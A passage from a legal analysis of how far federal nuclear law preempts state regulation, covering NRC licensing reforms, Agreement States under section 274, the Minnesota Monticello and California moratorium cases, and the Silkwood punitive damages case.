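Advance permission can be nearly automatic, as with a fishing license that anyone can buy. The Act adds a third property, a substantive safety finding. Before a power reactor operates, the NRC must find that the public will have adequate protection, and it must refuse any license it thinks would endanger public health. Under a general license, by contrast, the NRC decides once that a class of activity is acceptable, and nobody examines each person who then relies on that permission.

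Congress has sometimes relaxed the licensing procedure without dropping the required safety finding. Until the end of 1983, section 192 allowed the NRC to issue temporary licenses that let a reactor start before the required hearing had finished, initially at no more than 5 percent of full power. The NRC still had to find that the public would have adequate protection during the temporary operation.

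Most of the NRC's recent reforms affect how it reaches this finding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up licensing, and it has since changed several of its rules:

- An October 2026 rule lets applicants use safety evidence from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department has already authorized. The NRC calls this "an additional means" of demonstrating the safety functions of a design. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences that could affect safety, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported.
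- Another October rule aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year, and the simplest in about six months. They will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the standards for getting a license stay the same.
- A November rule concentrates the advisory committee's reviews on new designs and important safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) explained.

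The advisory committee rule comes closest to weakening the third property, because it could reduce outside scrutiny of some designs. It is also hard to reconcile with section 182 b., which in the July 2024 text requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor. The NRC cannot repeal that requirement by rule, although the committee could presumably write a shorter report on a familiar design. The NRC must still make a safety finding, though faster reviews may make it less reliable.

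The fourth property is continuous control: the NRC continues to regulate a reactor after approving it. It keeps inspectors at the plant, can change the license as its rules change, and can shut the reactor down if it becomes unsafe. Its authority continues after the reactor permanently stops operating, because someone must still hold a license for the radioactive material on the site.

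## The powers Congress left or returned to the states

The Act's licensing provisions show how much power Congress gave the AEC, but not whether the states kept any power over the same reactors. Congress dealt with the states in sections 271 and 274. Section 271, from 1954, left existing authority to regulate electricity unchanged. Section 274, added in 1959, allowed the AEC to transfer some of its regulation of radiation to a state. Neither section forbids states to regulate radiation, yet section 274 became the main evidence that they cannot do so without a federal agreement.

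### Electricity and section 271

By 1954, state utility commissions had long set electricity prices for households and businesses, and a federal commission regulated wholesale sales across state lines. Section 271 of the Act left unchanged the authority of federal, state and local agencies over "the generation, sale, or transmission of electric power". Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who sponsored the Act in the Senate, explained that "electricity is electricity" and that once a nuclear plant had produced it, the usual regulators should deal with it.

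Lawyers call a provision like this a savings clause. It preserves the powers an agency already has and creates no new ones, so a state that had no law on power lines gained no authority over them from section 271.

A dispute in California soon showed that Congress had written the clause more broadly than it intended. In the early 1960s the AEC was building a particle accelerator at Stanford University, and Congress had authorized $114 million for the project. The accelerator needed a lot of ordinary electricity. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric planned to supply it through a 220,000-volt overhead line, along a cleared strip 100 feet wide through the hills around the town of Woodside.

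Woodside and San Mateo County wanted the line underground. An underground line big enough for the first few years would have cost about $2.6 million, compared with less than $1 million for an overhead line, and the AEC would not pay all of the difference. When the town and the county refused permits in 1964, the federal government went to court to acquire rights over the land so the AEC could build the line itself.

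Federal agencies are normally immune from local zoning rules. But in *Joseph A. Maun v. United States of America* (1965), Judge Hamley held for the Ninth Circuit that section 271 required the AEC to follow the local ordinances. The government had argued that the clause covered only electricity from nuclear plants, while the accelerator would run on conventional power. Hamley replied that Congress could easily have written that limit into the clause if it had wanted one.

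Congress amended section 271 within months. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings in May and June 1965. Its printed record includes a statement by Hickenlooper, who had joined in introducing the bill, and a *San Francisco Chronicle* editorial headlined "L.B.J. for Beauty-AEC for Blight". *Public Law 89-135* (1965) became law on August 24, the day the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case. It limited section 271 to electricity from nuclear facilities that the Commission licenses, and added that the section gives no agency authority to "regulate, control, or restrict any activities of the Commission".

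Woodside still won a concession. Johnson (1965), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing Bill Amending the Atomic Energy Act*, accepted a compromise proposed by the conservationist Laurance Rockefeller. The AEC would build the overhead line at once. When the accelerator needed full power, in an estimated five to seven years, the AEC would replace that line with an underground one if the local area had made reasonable progress in burying its other power lines.

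The 1965 change protects the Commission, not the companies it licenses. A utility might argue that a state that restricts a licensed reactor also restricts the Commission's licensing of it. That reading would be strange for a law about a federal laboratory's power supply, and it would leave little of the state authority that the rest of section 271 preserves. The lack of a safety exception in section 271 is a more difficult problem. A state could describe a limit on radioactive discharges as a rule about "generation", and section 271 would not clearly rule that out.

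### What a state can take over

By the late 1950s, growing numbers of hospitals, universities and factories were using radioactive materials. Yates attributes the 1959 amendment to a greater need for local control. The purposes listed in the current section 274(a), in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, include clarifying the "respective responsibilities" of the states and the Commission and setting up a way for states to assume some federal responsibilities. Congress also recognized that further legislation might be desirable as the states became better at regulating these materials, so it evidently did not regard the 1959 division of labor as final.

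Subsection (b) lets the Commission agree with a state's governor to end its own regulation of certain materials in that state. An agreement can cover byproduct material, source material, and special nuclear material in quantities too small to form a critical mass. While the agreement lasts, "it is recognized that the State shall have authority" to regulate those materials to protect the public from radiation. States with such agreements are called Agreement States.

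The governor must first certify that the state has an adequate program for controlling radiation hazards and wants to take over regulation. The Commission must then find that the program is adequate to protect public health and compatible with the Commission's own. If both conditions hold, subsection (d) provides that the Commission "shall" enter into the agreement, so it cannot refuse a qualified state just to keep its own authority. Before signing, it must publish the proposed terms once a week for four weeks and take comments.

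Indiana became the 41st Agreement State in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). The NRC had published its assessment of the state's program for comment that May in *State of Indiana* (2026). Since September 30, Indiana has been responsible for about 213 licenses for medical, academic and industrial uses of radioactive material. For example, a hospital that treats thyroid cancer with radioactive iodine would now apply to the state for a license, and state inspectors would check how it stores the iodine and could take enforcement action over violations.

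Governor Mike Braun suggested that more state control could bring more reliable and affordable power. The agreement does little to achieve this, because subsection (c) prevents the NRC from giving states authority over the construction or operation of power reactors. Indiana must also keep its program compatible with the NRC's radiation safety rules as they change. The NRC was rewriting those rules at the time of the handover, according to *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (Cassel, 2026).

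### What the federal agency must keep

Under subsection (c), no agreement can end the Commission's authority over:

- the construction and operation of reactors and other production or utilization facilities, and, since a 1992 amendment, uranium enrichment plants
- imports and exports of nuclear materials and facilities
- the disposal of nuclear waste at sea
- the disposal of any other nuclear material that the Commission considers hazardous enough to need a federal license.

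Connecticut's agreement with the NRC, which took effect in September 2025, shows how authority is divided between the states and the NRC. The NRC transferred 104 licenses for radioactive material to the state but kept jurisdiction over the two reactors at Millstone. The state now regulates byproduct material at a Connecticut hospital, but the NRC still regulates it at a nuclear plant.

The Commission keeps some powers even over materials that a state has taken over regulating. It can require the manufacturer of a product such as a smoke detector to hold a federal license before transferring the product. Subsection (m) preserves the Commission's authority to protect national security and prevent the theft of special nuclear material.

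The Commission can also take back regulatory authority from a state. It must review agreements periodically, and under subsection (j) it can suspend or terminate one if public health requires this or the state has not complied with section 274. The state is normally entitled to notice and a hearing. In 1980 Congress allowed the Commission to suspend an agreement without a hearing if a dangerous situation needs immediate action and the state has failed to deal with it in a reasonable time. Such a suspension can last only as long as the emergency and go only as far as necessary to contain the danger.

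Congress gave more detailed instructions about uranium and thorium tailings. Under subsection (o), added in 1978, a state that regulates tailings must adopt standards that are stricter than the federal ones or, as far as practicable, equivalent to them. The state must also offer public hearings and allow cross-examination in licensing cases, and publish a written environmental analysis before major construction begins. A 1983 amendment lets a state adopt alternative requirements suited to local geology or weather if the Commission finds that they protect people equally well.

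States have a much smaller role in licensing reactors. Subsection (l) requires the Commission to notify a state promptly when someone applies for a license for an activity that the Commission must continue to regulate itself. State representatives can offer evidence, question witnesses and advise the Commission without having to support or oppose the application. Minnesota could therefore have argued before the Commission that Monticello needed stricter discharge limits. Subsection (i) also lets the Commission hire states to carry out inspections on its behalf, but it does not let them make the rules.

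Subsection (k) provides that nothing in section 274 affects state or local authority to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". So a county can apply its ordinary building code to a nuclear plant's parking garage, and a state can consider whether ratepayers will have to cover a reactor's cost overruns.

Subsection (c) divides power by subject and subsection (k) by purpose, and Congress did not explain how they fit together. If a state bans new reactors because they are too expensive, the subject of the ban is reactor construction, which the Commission must continue to regulate, but its purpose is economic. Environmental Law Reporter found that Congress deliberately left such cases to the courts. Heflin concludes that the amendment, which was meant to clarify the division of authority, left it unclear in practice.

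### The argument from ceded powers

Section 274 gives states a way to acquire some powers over radiation, and the case for an exclusive federal field depends heavily on what that implies about states that have not used it. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Congress created a procedure by which a state can take over the regulation of radiation hazards from certain materials.
2. It attached conditions, including federal findings that the state's program is adequate and compatible, and it let the Commission take the work back.
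3. If states already had the power to regulate those hazards, any state could skip the procedure and escape the conditions.
4. Congress would not have designed a procedure that was so easy to avoid, so it must have understood that a state without an agreement has no such power.
5. Congress prohibited agreements on the construction and operation of reactors, so a state has no way under section 274 to obtain power over their radiological safety.

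Contrary to what the argument assumes, a state with powers of its own could still have had a use for an agreement, because an agreement also ends federal regulation of the same materials. Without one, a hospital in a state with its own radiation law might need two licenses and face two sets of inspectors. A governor could reasonably sign an agreement to spare hospitals that trouble, or because subsection (i) lets the Commission train state employees. The wording of subsection (b) allows this reading, since it provides for "discontinuance" of the Commission's authority, not for a grant of authority to the state, and one can "recognize" a power that a state already has.

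Defenders of state power can also point out that section 274 never bans state regulation of radiation. Subsection (k) comes closest. It preserves state power to regulate for purposes other than radiation protection, but that does not forbid states from regulating radiation. It begins "Nothing in this section", so it only limits the effect of section 274 itself. In *Virginia Uranium*, six Supreme Court justices, in two separate opinions, read subsection (k) as a clarification that section 274 left other state powers alone. Subsection (c) does not settle the matter either, because it requires the Commission to "retain authority and responsibility" over reactors, and an agency can retain authority while sharing it.

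The best reply relies on how the rest of section 274 would work if states had power over radiation all along, rather than on treating subsection (k) as a ban. Under that reading, if the NRC refused an agreement because it found a state's program inadequate, the state could enforce the program anyway, alongside federal regulation. If the NRC terminated an agreement because the state was endangering the public, the state would no longer be the sole regulator but could still enforce its rules. Subsection (b) also recognizes state authority "During the duration of such an agreement", which is an odd phrase if the state had the same authority before and after the agreement.

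The 1959 committee reports strongly support this reply. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members came from both chambers, sent corresponding reports to the House and Senate. In them, the committee rejected "dual or concurrent jurisdiction" over radiation hazards from the three classes of nuclear material. A given material was to be regulated and licensed either by the AEC or by the states, "but not by both". On this account, Minnesota's limits on Monticello's discharges created the dual regulation Congress wanted to avoid, since the AEC was already regulating the same material.

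The reports also explained that subsection (k) was meant to make clear that states could still regulate AEC licensees for the "manifold health, safety, and economic purposes other than radiation protection". The committee thought that only the safety rules about radiation at a nuclear plant were federal, so a state could still regulate other hazards there, such as workers falling off ladders.

The committee accepted that the technical safety questions about reactors were too complex for any state to handle in the foreseeable future. This makes it hard to argue that states could regulate reactors without an agreement. If they could, Congress would have required federal approval for a state to license a hospital's cobalt source, but not for the same state to set radiation limits for a power reactor.

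The argument is therefore stronger than the silence of subsection (k) suggests, but much of its force comes from the committee reports. For materials that states can take over, the statute alone still provides good evidence in the phrase about the duration of an agreement and the ease with which states could otherwise evade the conditions. For reactors, a judge reading only the statute must make a larger inference, that states are prohibited from regulating them because the Commission cannot give its own authority away.

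The Congress of 1959 seems to have believed that the 1954 Act had already excluded the states, and it may have been wrong about what the earlier Congress did. Such a mistake would matter much less because the 1959 amendment is itself a federal statute. If the amendment's procedure makes sense only when federal authority is exclusive, a court can infer exclusivity from the amendment without deciding what Congress meant in 1954.

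### Radioactive air pollution

Congress later gave states a power over reactors that section 274 had withheld. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 defined "air pollutant" to include radioactive substances, and named source, special nuclear and byproduct material among them. Because the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter air pollution limits than federal ones, this definition allowed states to limit the radioactive gases released from nuclear plants.

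The 1977 air pollution law named the materials regulated under the Atomic Energy Act one by one, and that specific wording probably mattered. The federal water pollution law of 1972 had also listed "radioactive materials" among its pollutants, and Yates described a Tenth Circuit decision that this covered discharges from nuclear plants. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1976, holding that Congress had not meant to include materials that the AEC already regulated under the Atomic Energy Act.

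Under section 122 of the Clean Air Act, the NRC can block one of these state limits at a particular nuclear facility if it finds, after a hearing, that applying the limit there would endanger public health or safety. The limit then does not apply to that facility unless the President decides otherwise within 90 days. For example, the NRC might use this power if a plant could meet a state's limit only by holding back gas in a way that made an accident more likely. The NRC cannot reject a state's limit merely because it is stricter than the NRC's own.

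In 1990 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to leave the regulation of radioactive air emissions from NRC-licensed facilities to the NRC if the NRC's rules protected the public with an ample margin of safety. It again preserved states' right to adopt stricter limits. Minnesota could therefore try to restrict the radioactive gases from Monticello's stack, but it still could not set its own limits on the radioactive liquid the plant releases into the river.

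The Clean Air Act fits the argument from ceded powers, because Congress would have had little need to grant states this authority if they already had it. But the grant came in 1977, eighteen years after section 274 and six years after the Eighth Circuit ruled against Minnesota. It is better evidence that Congress by then accepted the courts' view and wanted an exception to it than it is of what Congress intended in the 1950s.

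## How courts concluded that nuclear safety was an occupied field

Minnesota wrote its own limits on radioactive releases from the Monticello plant while the reactor was still under construction. In March 1969 its Pollution Control Agency prepared a draft permit that allowed the plant's stack to release an average of 0.01 curies per second over a year and 0.05 curies per second over any seven days. (A curie is the amount of a substance in which 37 billion atoms decay every second.) In January 1970 the AEC wrote to Representative Joseph Karth that its staff were reviewing a much higher limit of 0.48 curies per second, which the utility had proposed. Over a full year, that limit would have allowed about 15 million curies, compared with 315,000 under Minnesota's annual limit.

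The state agency approved the permit on May 12, 1969, and its director informed the AEC nine days later. The final limits were probably close to the draft's. *Jurisdiction--Atomic Energy--Federal Pre-emption and State Regulation of Radioactive Air Pollution* (1970), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, put them at about 2 percent of the AEC's levels, and the draft limit of 0.01 was also about 2 percent of the AEC's 0.48.

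The utility expected typical stack emissions of around 0.01 curies per second, so Minnesota was asking it to guarantee roughly the performance it had predicted, with little margin. Northern States Power complained that it could not run the plant economically on those terms. In *Northern States Power Company v. State of Minnesota*, Chief Judge Devitt (1970) recorded that both sides agreed the plant could not start up without violating some of the state's conditions. To try to comply, the company would have had to alter the plant substantially and commission equipment that did not yet exist, so the plant could satisfy both sets of rules in principle but not as built.

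Minnesota's draft also required the company to treat exhaust gases at least as well as charcoal filters would, and to inspect fuel rods and reject any that might leak. Such conditions on equipment and fuel weakened the state's claim that it was only controlling pollution.

Neither the trial court nor the appeals court decided whose limits were better. The parties had agreed before trial to leave that question out of the case.

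### The Eighth Circuit's grounds

Devitt ruled for the company in December 1970, holding that Congress had expressly preempted the field in 1959 when it required the AEC to "retain authority and responsibility" over reactors. Chief Judge Matthes (1971), in *Northern States Power Company, Appellee, v. the State of Minnesota*, reached the same result more cautiously, inferring Congress's intent from several kinds of evidence.

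The court relied mainly on the argument from ceded powers under section 274, which the 1959 committee report supported. Matthes also pointed to a bill the AEC sent to Congress in 1957, which would have let states set their own radiation standards for activities the AEC licensed. The AEC had abandoned that idea by 1959. The court counted this as evidence against dual regulation, though a vote by Congress rejecting the idea would have been stronger evidence.

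The court also gave "respectful consideration" to the AEC's reading of the Act. On May 2, 1969, the AEC had issued a rule denying that states could regulate radiation from reactors. That was three weeks after Minnesota sent it the draft permit and ten days before the state approved the final version. The AEC was hardly neutral, since it was defining its own exclusive authority during a dispute about that authority, but its officials had taken the same position at the 1959 hearings.

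Matthes turned to the licensing system only after that, as "further evidence". He quoted a legal treatise that described the system as probably more pervasive than any the Supreme Court had considered in comparable cases. Finally, he argued that the country needed uniform rules. Both sides had acknowledged that discharge limits affect a reactor's design and cost. In the court's view, Congress had left the balance between industrial progress and safety to the AEC.

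Judge Van Oosterhout, dissenting, agreed that Congress had taken complete control of reactor licensing and that no state could permit what the AEC prohibited, but he did not think this stopped a state from adding stricter limits. He reasoned that because states already controlled nonradioactive pollution from nuclear plants, the AEC could never have had unified control of the plants' waste. He also objected that nobody had shown Minnesota's limits were overprotective, because the trial court had refused to hear testimony on whether they were reasonable.

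Judges Devitt and Van Oosterhout drew opposite conclusions from a 1959 exchange about Minnesota. The Joint Committee's lawyer named Minnesota as the first state that had tried to license reactors and asked whether the amendment would clarify the state's position. The AEC's Robert Lowenstein answered that the bill was not meant to deal with any specific situation. Devitt thought Congress had foreseen the conflict and acted to settle it, while Van Oosterhout thought Congress had foreseen it and chosen not to settle it.

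The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972, but it pointed out in 1983 that it had approved only the result, not the reasoning. Lower courts therefore went eleven years without a Supreme Court explanation of why states could not regulate radiation from reactors.

### California's moratorium

The next case was about used nuclear fuel, which remains dangerous for thousands of years. Utilities had built small storage pools at their reactors because they expected to send the fuel away for reprocessing. When that did not happen, the pools began to fill. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. et al. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983), the country had about 8,000 metric tons of used fuel and could expect about 72,000 by 2000. A reactor with nowhere to put its used fuel would eventually have to shut down.

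In 1976 California's legislature barred the state's Energy Commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated method of permanent waste disposal. The legislature could overrule such a finding. A separate provision required the Commission to check that each plant would have enough temporary storage.

The legislature passed these measures as a milder alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that would also have blocked new plants over waste. According to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983), the aim was to reduce the initiative's popular appeal. Voters rejected Proposition 15 that June.

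Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978. A federal district court agreed that the Atomic Energy Act preempted both provisions, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the moratorium. At the Supreme Court, the federal government supported the utilities, while about thirty other states, including Minnesota, supported California.

The Court declined to rule on the storage provision, because nobody could know whether the Commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. It agreed to rule on the moratorium because a nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, and a utility could spend millions of dollars before learning whether the state would let it proceed.

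### How the Supreme Court defined the field

Justice White, writing for seven of the nine justices, weighed the presumption in favor of traditional state powers against the former federal monopoly over nuclear technology. Those state powers included regulating electricity, which states had done for decades.

White reasoned that when Congress opened the industry to private companies, it gave the AEC exclusive jurisdiction to license the possession and use of nuclear materials. On these subjects, "no role was left for the States". But Congress had not given the AEC authority over economic questions, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought it almost inconceivable that Congress would have left them unregulated.

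White found support for state control of those questions in section 271 and in the 1954 debates. Representative Cole was asked in the House whether the bill required the AEC to decide if the public needed a new plant. He replied that existing federal and state authorities regulated that, and said, "We do not touch that in any respect."

In White's account, the 1959 amendment reinforced a division that Congress had already made, and the 1965 change to section 271 did not alter it. The federal government therefore controlled safety and the "nuclear" aspects of a plant. The states decided whether they needed more power, what kind of plant should supply it, where the plant could be built and what customers should pay.

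California conceded that states could not regulate the safety of a plant's construction or operation, but argued that a state could refuse all new plants until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. Justice White rejected the argument. He held that federal law occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, except for powers Congress had expressly ceded to the states, and that a moratorium based on safety fell within that field. A footnote listed the exceptions as agreements under section 274, control of radioactive air pollution, and certain siting and land use requirements that Congress had authorized in 1980.

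### Why the moratorium survived

The outcome now depended on why California had acted. The state assembly committee behind the bill had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning". It warned that without a permanent disposal site, used fuel would clog the system and cause unpredictable costs or shutdowns. The Ninth Circuit had also noted that the state would have judged whether a disposal method was safe under the Proposition 15 initiative, but under the moratorium it only had to determine whether a federally approved method existed.

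The utilities had several objections:

- The moratorium would end once a disposal method existed, however expensive it was. White replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government had chosen a method.
- California already had a public utilities commission that could reject uneconomic plants one by one. White saw no reason why the legislature could not make the same decision for all of them.
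- A state worried about cost would also have stopped its utilities from building nuclear plants elsewhere. White found no sign that any of them planned to.
- Proposition 15 and other parts of California's nuclear laws were more openly about safety. White answered that those measures were not before the Court.

White declined to look further into the state's motives because legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons, and because a state that wanted to stop nuclear construction could do so anyway by refusing, on economic grounds, to certify each plant. The Court accepted California's stated purpose and held that the moratorium fell outside the occupied field.

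The moratorium also had to pass a test for conflict with federal law. In 1977 the NRC had refused to stop licensing reactors while the waste problem remained unsolved. White read the refusal as a judgment that it was safe to build more reactors, which did not oblige anyone to build them. Congress had also passed a nuclear waste law shortly before the Court heard the case. The Senate had voted to declare that the new law satisfied any requirement for an approved disposal technology, which would have ended California's moratorium. The House removed that language, and its manager for the bill said this was to avoid preemption.

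The last argument was that California was frustrating Congress's goal of developing nuclear power. White conceded that this argument had "considerable force", but concluded that Congress had left states enough authority to slow or stop nuclear development for economic reasons. He added that Congress could change the law if it disliked the result.

### Justice Blackmun's narrower field

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that California should win but thought the Court had defined the federal field too broadly. In his view, Congress had reserved only the question of how to build and operate a nuclear plant safely. A state could still refuse to have one for any reason, including fear of a meltdown.

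Blackmun's best argument was that if states could not consider the dangers of nuclear power, no public body would weigh them against the alternatives. The NRC judges whether a proposed reactor is safe enough, but it does not compare the reactor with a coal plant or a dam, so the choice would be left to the utility. He also argued that Congress had encouraged nuclear power to give states another source of energy and had never required them to accept it.

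Blackmun also called the majority's statements about safety bans "dictum", meaning remarks not needed to decide the case. Since the Court had found California's motive to be economic, it did not have to rule on a ban based on safety. This is a fair point, but the broad definition of the field did affect White's reasoning, because it made the state's motive matter.

### The argument in steps

White's reasoning can be set out as seven premises and conclusions, each with the feature of the Act behind it:

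1. States traditionally decide whether they need a power plant and what its electricity should cost, and Congress left them that role. Section 271 supports this, and the Court relied on it.
2. States had no similar tradition of regulating nuclear technology. Federal ownership supports this. The Court mentioned the monopoly as background but did not treat ownership as the source of exclusive federal power.
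3. In 1954 Congress admitted private companies to the industry only under AEC licenses, and gave states no part in the licensing. The bans on unlicensed activity support this, and the Court relied on them most heavily.
4. In 1959 Congress let states take over some materials by agreement but kept reactors federal. Subsections (b) and (c) of section 274 support this, and the Court relied on them as confirmation.
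5. Congress distinguished radiation protection from other reasons for regulating. Subsection (k) supports this. The Court relied on it too, while acknowledging that the subsection gives states no new power.
6. Federal law therefore occupies the field of nuclear safety, apart from powers expressly ceded to the states. The Court relied on the ceded powers only to mark exceptions.
7. A state ban on new plants falls inside the field if its purpose is safety and outside if its purpose is economic. The Court relied on section 271 and subsection (k) for the distinction, though neither explains how to identify a state's purpose.

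The Eighth Circuit had reached the sixth step by a different path, as this comparison shows:

| Feature of the Act | Eighth Circuit, 1971 | Supreme Court, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ownership | Mentioned as history | Mentioned as background |
| Licensing | Relied on as further evidence | Relied on as the main ground |
| Inspection and enforcement | Mentioned in passing | Ignored |
| State authority over electricity (section 271) | Ignored | Relied on to limit the field |
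| State agreements and federal control of reactors (section 274(b) and (c)) | Relied on as the main ground | Relied on as confirmation |
| Regulation for other purposes (section 274(k)) | Relied on | Relied on, with a caveat |

Inspection and enforcement had almost no influence on either decision, although reactor safety depends heavily on them. Neither court suggested that states would have kept their powers if the AEC had employed fewer inspectors or imposed smaller fines.

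### Would licensing alone have been enough?

White's argument is weakest where it moves from the third step to the sixth. The provisions White cited for the AEC's exclusive jurisdiction require companies to get federal licenses, but they do not provide that a federal license is enough. A distillery, for example, needs a federal permit and usually a state license too.

In *Huron Portland Cement Co. v. Detroit* (1960), which Van Oosterhout cited, the Supreme Court let Detroit enforce smoke limits against ships whose boilers federal inspectors had approved. The case shows that federal approval of a machine does not automatically exempt it from local health rules. The comparison is imperfect because the AEC and Minnesota were both regulating radioactive discharges, while in Detroit the inspectors were checking whether the boilers were safe and the city was controlling air pollution.

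White took his test for an occupied field, whether the federal law "in any way" regulates the matter, from *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.*, a 1947 case about grain warehouses. But Congress had amended the statute in *Rice* to make federal authority over licensed warehouses "exclusive". The Atomic Energy Act has no equivalent sentence for reactors, so a court applying the *Rice* test to it must first find another basis for exclusivity.

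Some supporters of preemption also doubted that the 1954 Act was enough to preempt the states. Judge Devitt wrote that the Act did not clearly express Congress's intent, but that the 1959 amendment did. He quoted a New York State Bar Association committee, which concluded that Congress had preempted the states in 1959 if it had not already done so. The AEC's 1957 bill is harder to interpret. If the AEC thought states needed new legislation before they could set radiation standards, it must have believed the 1954 Act excluded them. But the AEC was willing to propose dual regulation, which suggests that it did not then consider state standards incompatible with a comprehensive licensing system.

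The opposing argument rests on White's opinion, which found that the 1954 Act itself excluded the states and used section 274 only to reinforce that conclusion. Federal licensing also came with an unusual history of government monopoly and a national policy of developing the industry. A court in the early 1970s might have thought all this enough to exclude the states. But White wrote 24 years after the amendment that added section 274 and 11 years after the Court had affirmed the Minnesota decision, and he did not have to consider how to read the Act without that section.

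Federal licensing alone would probably have stopped a state from requiring its own safety license for a reactor, and even Van Oosterhout thought Congress had preempted such state licenses. It is much less likely to have defeated stricter state discharge limits. Without section 274, Minnesota could have argued that the AEC's limits were a national minimum. The company would then have needed to show an actual conflict at the trial Van Oosterhout wanted, with evidence about what the state's limits would cost and whether they were reasonable.

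Subsection (k) would not have been enough by itself either. White, too, read it as limiting only the effect of section 274, although Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the Eighth Circuit could have struck down Minnesota's limits under subsection (k) alone.

### Criticism of the economic-purpose test

Tarlock, a law professor, approved of the result in the California case but criticized White's opinion, partly because it mixed statements from periods when the Court favored federal power with statements from periods when it favored the states. Tarlock thought this left lower courts with no usable standard for preemption. *State Power and Preemption in the Nuclear Energy Field*, a student note published in 1984, similarly found no definitive formula in the Court's cases, only a subjective balancing of state and federal interests that varied with the facts.

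Tarlock's more serious complaint was that it was a "fiction" to say California's law was aimed at economic problems and not radiation, because the two cannot be separated in practice. Used fuel is expensive to store because it is dangerous. Laurence Tribe, California's lawyer in the case, had written in a 1979 article that the state wanted to spare its citizens the "psychic and economic costs" of managing waste without a safe method of disposal. Tribe had also worked out the economic defense in that article, expecting the Court to find direct safety regulation preempted.

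If a state can save its law by describing it as economic, the result depends partly on how well the legislature's lawyers prepare the record. Tarlock warned that states with less carefully drafted statutes might lose. Courts could uphold one moratorium because a committee wrote about storage costs and strike down an identical one because a committee wrote about cancer. Blackmun expressed the same concern about "the elusive test of legislative motive" in his concurrence, and it appeared again decades later in the lead opinion in *Virginia Uranium*.

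The Court's decision was defensible, in part because California's economic concern was real. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found that some reactors might have to close by the mid-1990s for lack of storage, and a plant that closes early can leave customers paying for electricity they never receive. Striking down the moratorium because some legislators also feared radiation would have prevented California from acting on a problem within its authority.

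The fiction also has limits. White wrote that a state could not regulate the construction or operation of a nuclear plant, even for reasons unrelated to safety, because that would directly conflict with the NRC's authority. Minnesota therefore could not have saved its discharge limits by claiming that they were meant to promote tourism. A declared economic purpose helps a state that wants to refuse new plants, which it could do anyway through its ordinary power over electricity. Tarlock also thought the Court was right to define the conflict between state and federal law narrowly and to stop deferring blindly to the NRC.

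But this defense makes the ban on safety motives look rather pointless. If states can refuse nuclear plants for economic reasons, and courts will not question the reasons they give, then the rule mainly penalizes legislatures that openly state their safety concerns. Blackmun's distinction between whether to build a plant and how to build it would have protected the NRC's authority over reactor design just as well, while letting California admit that it was worried about both money and radiation.

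## Where the field of nuclear safety ends

The Supreme Court's 1983 opinion upholding California's moratorium implied that a jury could not punish a nuclear company for unsafe conduct, but less than nine months later the Court allowed a jury to do so. The side relying on state law also won the Court's nuclear preemption cases in 1988, 1990 and 2019, so most rulings striking down state laws have come from lower courts.

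### Karen Silkwood's plutonium

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984) arose from a contamination that nobody has fully explained. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a plant near Crescent, Oklahoma, where Kerr-McGee made plutonium fuel pins under a federal license. On November 5, 1974, after she ground and polished plutonium samples, a monitor found contamination on her left hand, right wrist, upper arm, neck, hair and nostrils. Staff cleaned it off, but monitors found more the next day, after she did paperwork in the laboratory.

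On the third day she arrived at work already highly contaminated. A company team found plutonium in several rooms of her apartment, with especially high levels in the bathroom, kitchen and bedroom. Many of her belongings had to be destroyed. She died on November 13 in a car accident that the Court described as unrelated.

Both sides agreed at trial that someone had added plutonium to Karen Silkwood's urine samples, but there was no evidence of who had done it. The jury rejected Kerr-McGee's claim that she had taken plutonium from the plant to embarrass the company.

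Her father sued under Oklahoma law. The jury awarded $500,000 for personal injury, $5,000 for damaged property and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and discourage others from doing the same. The Tenth Circuit upheld only the $5,000. It held that Oklahoma's workers' compensation system covered the injuries, and that a punitive award intruded on federal regulation as much as a state statute would. The Supreme Court reviewed only the ruling on punitive damages.

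Kerr-McGee's safety record was mixed. The federal investigation of the incident found one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. But a federal official testified that the company was not meeting the requirement to keep radiation exposure as low as it reasonably could. The plant also lost track of 4.4 kilograms of plutonium between 1972 and 1976, slightly more than the permitted 0.5 percent of what it received.

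### Why the punitive award survived

The Court voted five to four to uphold the state's power to award punitive damages. White, again writing for the majority, accepted that damages can work like regulation, because a company that ignores a state's standard of care may have to pay. He concluded that Congress had been "quite willing to accept" that consequence.

Part of White's argument was that Congress had provided no federal remedy for people injured by radiation from a licensed plant. He found it hard to believe that Congress had abolished their state remedies without saying so.

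His main evidence was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which amended the Atomic Energy Act. Companies considering nuclear power had worried that lawsuits after an accident could bankrupt them. The 1957 law let the government require the operator of a licensed plant to obtain up to $60 million in private insurance or other financial protection. The government would cover the next $500 million, and the law capped total liability for one accident at $560 million.

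This system would have made little sense if the 1954 Act had already barred injured people from suing under state law, because the companies would have had much less to insure against. The committee report on the 1957 bill described the rights of injured people as "established by State law". When Congress amended the system in 1966, the Joint Committee considered replacing state claims with a federal one but decided against it, partly because it expected strong opposition.

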